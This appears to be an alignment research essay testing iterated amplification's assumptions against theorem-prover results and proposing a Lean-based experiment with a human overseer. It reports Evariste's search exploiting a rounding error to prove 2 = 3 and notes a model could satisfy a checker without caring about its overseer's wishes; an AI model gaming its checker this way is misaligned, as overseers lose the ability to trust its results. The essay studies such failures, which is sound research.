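Iterated amplification assumes that a system built from copies of an aligned model stays aligned, that a faster model trained to imitate this system stays aligned too, and that some people can reach any level of ability by repeating the two steps. Theorem provers improve through a similar loop, but their success often doesn't support these assumptions, because with a proof checker in the loop, the experiment would have succeeded even if the assumption being tested were false.

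### Combining the parts of a proof

Proof search plays the role of amplification in the provers, calling a model many times and combining the results. The argument for counting it as evidence about amplification is that no call needs to see the whole proof. When DeepSeek's small prover fills a gap in an outline, it works on one claim at a time, and the results still combine into a proof of the theorem. Perhaps an overseer could combine narrow answers about a transit system just as reliably.

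However, the reliability comes from Lean. If its kernel is sound, correct parts always combine into a correct whole, whatever the model outputs, so these systems could not have shown that combining parts is risky.

Models often propose bad splits, and the provers depend on catching them. *Goedel-Code-Prover* makes 32 parallel runs at each problem. It discards 31.8% to 46.4% of the runs because an automatic test rejects at least one of the proposed lemmas. Separately, in 44.9% to 59.4% of attempted splits, it fails to prove that the lemmas imply the original goal.

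Some bad splits pass such tests and leave a lemma that the prover can't prove. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a prover that removes a lemma from its plan when it disproves the lemma. If it runs out of budget instead, it writes a report on where the proof stalled. In the report, it either flags the lemma as probably false or judges it too hard and suggests smaller lemmas. This advice is used in the next version of the plan. The diagnosis may be wrong, but the gap in the proof stays visible until Lean accepts something that fills it.

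A bad split of the transit question leaves no visible gap in the answer. Suppose the overseer H asks about costs, passenger numbers and waiting times, but not about how long the existing lines would close during construction. The model X answers every question, and H writes a conclusion that looks as complete as it would have with the missing question. The next model then learns to give that conclusion directly.

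Outside formal logic, the person or model that combines the answers also has to catch the errors in them. *J-Zero* (2026) prompts a model to split a task into three to five subtasks, then merge the answers, resolve contradictions and fix obvious errors, so less obvious errors would presumably remain.

Even checking the splits takes human work. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that the researchers read 120 model-written splits of questions needing several facts and judged 103 valid. If a large question depended on six such splits in a row, each with an independent 86% chance of being valid, all six would be valid about 40% of the time.

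But valid splits and correct answers wouldn't show whether the assumption holds either, because it concerns what the combined system tries to do, and an aligned system can make mistakes. Of the provers, Evariste came closest to being a combined system with the wrong aim when its search combined valid steps to exploit a rounding error and prove that 2 = 3.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) argued that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting a model think for longer might preserve it, if the model already wanted to be aligned. The provers use search to pursue a simple goal, acceptance by the checker, so Evariste's exploit fits his argument about tree search. The exploit is not evidence for or against his hope about longer thinking.

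### Learning from the search

For a prover, distillation means training the model on proofs that search has found. If the model learns a bad habit, it may try tactics that fail or write proofs that Lean rejects, but this only wastes compute as long as the checker is sound and the statement is right. In iterated amplification, the same kind of fault can enter H's answers and then the next model.

The provers are evidence against one worry about distillation, that small losses from imitation will build up over many rounds until the model is useless. OpenAI's Lean prover improved over eight rounds, and Evariste trained continuously for days.

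In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) explains how a similar loop avoids this in Go. A program can be weak but aligned, in the sense that it is trying to win, or strong but misaligned, if it is very good at reaching positions that it wrongly rates as favourable. Tree search can steer a game towards such positions, but it also looks at what follows from them, which helps correct the ratings. Retraining only approximates the search, so it should make the program slightly weaker and less aligned. The program still improves overall because the gains from search outweigh these losses.

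On this view, distillation can be imperfect as long as the next amplification step can repair the damage. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a long summary with comments by Christiano, describes amplification as raising a system's ability from a level X to X + a, and distillation as lowering it to X + a − d. A round is therefore worthwhile only if a is greater than d. AlexMennen applies much the same condition to alignment.

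In Go, the repairs ultimately depend on the rules, which decide who has won, whereas in iterated amplification they depend on H, who can repair only the errors that H or the assisting copies notice. The provers therefore show that a loop can recover from imperfect distillation when something outside the model identifies the errors, but not that a human overseer would identify enough of them.

In Evariste, the loop also failed in one case with a checker still in the search. Lample and colleagues improved the policy by training it on the shortest accepted proofs, but not by training it on the search's preferences at all goals, so the choice of what to imitate seems to have mattered more than imitation itself.

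This result is evidence that imitating a search is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about imitating an overseer. AlphaZero learned very successfully from its search's preferences. In iterated amplification, H would give X a considered answer instead of a record of everything a search tried. That answer resembles a finished proof, except that no checker has accepted it.

Training a prover can also change things that the reward doesn't measure, such as how often Goedel-Prover used `try` or how closely the model trained by Ren and colleagues followed its own plans. These are harmless changes of style, much less serious than a new goal. They are relevant to amplification because Christiano, in a comment on the summary, says he prefers to distil by training a model to maximize the overseer's approval. If H's approval doesn't reflect something H values, training could remove that quality from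 the model's behavior in the same way.

### Is AlphaZero already iterated amplification?

Christiano calls AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his approach, and the two match closely. Tree search amplifies the network, and training distils the search's choices back into it. The search breaks the question "What is the best move here?" into questions about the positions that each move leads to. If this is iterated amplification, the method has already taken a program from random play to superhuman strength.

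Theorem provers resemble iterated amplification even more closely, because a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need a proof, much as H splits a question into parts that all need an answer. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model also learned to propose the split. Someone who believes the third assumption could therefore argue that machines already reach high ability through decomposition, and have learned to decompose problems themselves.

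AlphaProof went from imitating human proof steps to solving olympiad problems that its earlier versions couldn't solve even with much more search. This shows that search and distillation together can take a model very far, and makes it hard to argue that a model can't keep improving by learning from its own slower reasoning. But the power of this loop was never the most disputed part of iterated amplification. The summary lists an argument for it among the contributions of Christiano's research agenda, and Christiano comments that he hadn't added much to that argument because others had already covered it.

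The disagreement is over what happens without an outside result. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's predictions from losing all contact with reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for his experiments. In the 2018 puzzle experiments, Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions with an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, because early tests suggested this made training more stable.

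Another commenter asked whether the model in iterated amplification is also grounded, since H has no model to consult at the lowest level. It is grounded only at that level. The result of a game of Go provides a training target for every position in the game, including the first. In iterated amplification, H's unaided answers to the smallest transit questions can't correct a mistake that H makes when combining them, and there is no result to check the larger answer against.

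Another advantage of theorem proving is that every theorem with a Lean proof can, by definition, be broken down into small steps. If a prover fails on such a theorem, it hasn't found the steps, so the failure isn't evidence that the problem can't be decomposed. Nor does proving these theorems show that other kinds of problem can be. Nobody knows whether the judgement that goes into a good transit system can be divided into questions small enough for a person to answer, as the third assumption requires.

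DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also doesn't show that a trusted person's way of splitting problems would be good enough. Its training examples for combining planning and proof came only from outlines in which the small prover had proved every claim, so Lean had already removed the outlines that failed. Even then, the olympiad outline that DeepSeek printed left nearly all the difficulty in one claim.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* gives each split a score that predicts whether the lemmas will be provable. On one benchmark, the score ranks a successful case above an unsuccessful one about 90% of the time. The developers could measure this because they knew which lemmas the system later proved. An overseer who splits policy questions has no such record of which splits worked, so a model that learns from the overseer would copy the bad splits too.

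### Training on combined answers without a checker

A better test of iterated amplification would keep the correct answers out of training and use them only to score the result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks much simpler than theorem proving. A supplied plan divides a hard problem into easier ones. The model answers the easier ones, and a fixed rule or the model itself combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer as if it were correct, and the next round uses harder problems.

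In one task, a small Transformer finds routes through a grid of connected rooms. It first learns to cross single rooms, then trains on grids of two to 13 rooms, using routes it put together from its own answers for smaller parts. A model that could cross 99.4% of single rooms at the start finished with an average accuracy of 80.9% on the larger grids. One that started at 79.9% finished at 19.4%, because more of the routes it trained on were wrong. Models that trained on their own direct answers to the larger grids improved little or not at all.

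In a second task, addition, the combination rule is itself faulty. It splits long numbers into blocks, adds the blocks separately and writes the sums next to each other. This works for 1133 + 2244, where the sums 33 and 77 give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the sums 33 and 105 are also correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405. With these mistakes in the training data, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

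Shin and colleagues knew that the rule fails when a digit carries over from one block to the next. Once they filtered out those cases, the model improved again and could even solve test sums that needed such a carry. A human overseer can filter out only the failures they know about.

The third task shows that correct training answers may not be enough. The model must find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the rule takes the longer of the runs in two shorter strings. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four. Filtering out such cases removes the wrong answers but also the examples of runs that cross the join. The trained model did well overall, but it almost always failed when the run across the join was three or more symbols longer than any run in either part. Similarly, a problem with a transit system that appears only when all its parts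 operate together might never appear in the answers to H's subquestions.

The experiment closest to iterated amplification used questions such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", from a dataset with annotations that split such questions into simpler ones. Three language models of different sizes were trained on the answers obtained by combining the answers to the simpler questions. All three became better at answering the full questions directly. Models trained on their own direct answers made little progress.

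The improvement came even though many of the training answers were wrong. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's combined answers and 65% of the largest model's were correct. This is better evidence for iterated amplification than any of the provers' results, because training could have failed and no checker removed the wrong answers. But the questions needed at most four steps, each with a definite answer, and the models had first learned the single steps from correct answers. Shin and colleagues leave open how to find and validate splits in less controlled settings.

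Combined answers also helped prepare a model for reinforcement learning with a checker. On chains of five text operations, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward. A model first trained briefly on combined answers, only 77% of them correct, then improved steadily with reinforcement learning. Decomposition may therefore work well with reinforcement learning, by providing a start on problems where every attempt would otherwise fail.

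### A test with Lean

Lean would allow a similar experiment with much longer chains of reasoning. The following design is a suggestion, not an account of an existing experiment:

1. Train a model X on short human-written proofs. Avoid a general model that may already have learned from Lean's verdicts on its own attempts.
2. Give a human overseer H a harder theorem. H writes a list of lemmas, sends each to a copy of X, and assembles the replies into a proof. H works without Lean and can reject a reply only by reading it and finding a fault.
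3. Train X to write the assembled proof directly from the theorem. Then repeat the process with harder theorems.
4. After the last round, use Lean to score the assembled proofs and X's own proofs of separate test theorems. The researchers shouldn't see these scores earlier, or they might use them to adjust the training.

H should be someone who couldn't prove the hardest theorems alone, such as an undergraduate working on olympiad problems. Otherwise H could judge the finished proofs, and the experiment would resemble ordinary training on expert feedback. A second model could learn to imitate H and produce most of the training data, as in the 2018 experiments.

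Two other versions, with the same theorems and the same amount of computation, would help to explain the result:

| Version | What X trains on | Lean's role |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | All the proofs that H assembles | Scoring only |
| With a filter | Only the assembled proofs that Lean accepts | Training and scoring |
| Without an overseer | X's own complete proofs | Scoring only |

If the main version did nearly as well as the version with a filter, H's judgement would be an adequate replacement for the checker on these problems. If the main version did no better than the version without an overseer, H's splits would add nothing.

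Lean could also show where the errors came from. Shin and colleagues prove that the error rate of combined answers is at most ε + ξ. Here ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ is the chance that the combination would be wrong even if every part were right. Lean can measure ε by checking the lemmas' proofs, and ξ by checking whether the lemmas imply the theorem.

Suppose H uses five lemmas per theorem, and X's proof of each lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong. Then ε is at most 25%. If the lemmas also fail to imply the theorem in 5% of H's splits, at most 30% of the assembled proofs are wrong. They would still be more accurate than X's direct attempts if X failed on more than 30% of the same theorems.

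The scores would also show whether each amplification step makes up for what distillation loses. If X steadily went on to prove theorems that H and the original X couldn't prove together, that would support the third assumption. If H stayed confident while Lean accepted fewer and fewer of the assembled proofs, that would be evidence that errors build up without the overseer noticing.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because Lean rejects a proof with one misspelt name, whereas a transit plan can still work despite many small mistakes. The researchers could reduce this problem by having a program flag invalid Lean syntax without checking the proof. Shin and colleagues used a similar filter when their models wrote command-line programs.

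Even a complete success would leave much of the proposal untested. A correct lemma remains correct wherever H uses it, but a forecast of passenger numbers may depend on the other choices in the plan. Proving a theorem also wouldn't require H to decide whether a cheaper line justifies worse service for one district. The experiment would therefore show that an overseer can combine precise answers to precise questions, which is much easier than combining uncertain forecasts and value judgements.

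The two assumptions about alignment would be hardly any better supported. In the summary's example of alignment, a user wants a wall painted blue. An aligned AI tries to paint it the colour the user wants, even if it wrongly guesses green. A formal theorem leaves no such guess to make, because its statement defines exactly what counts as success. Lean could confirm that X had proved the theorem, but X might prove it equally well whether it cared about H's wishes or only about producing accepted proofs.
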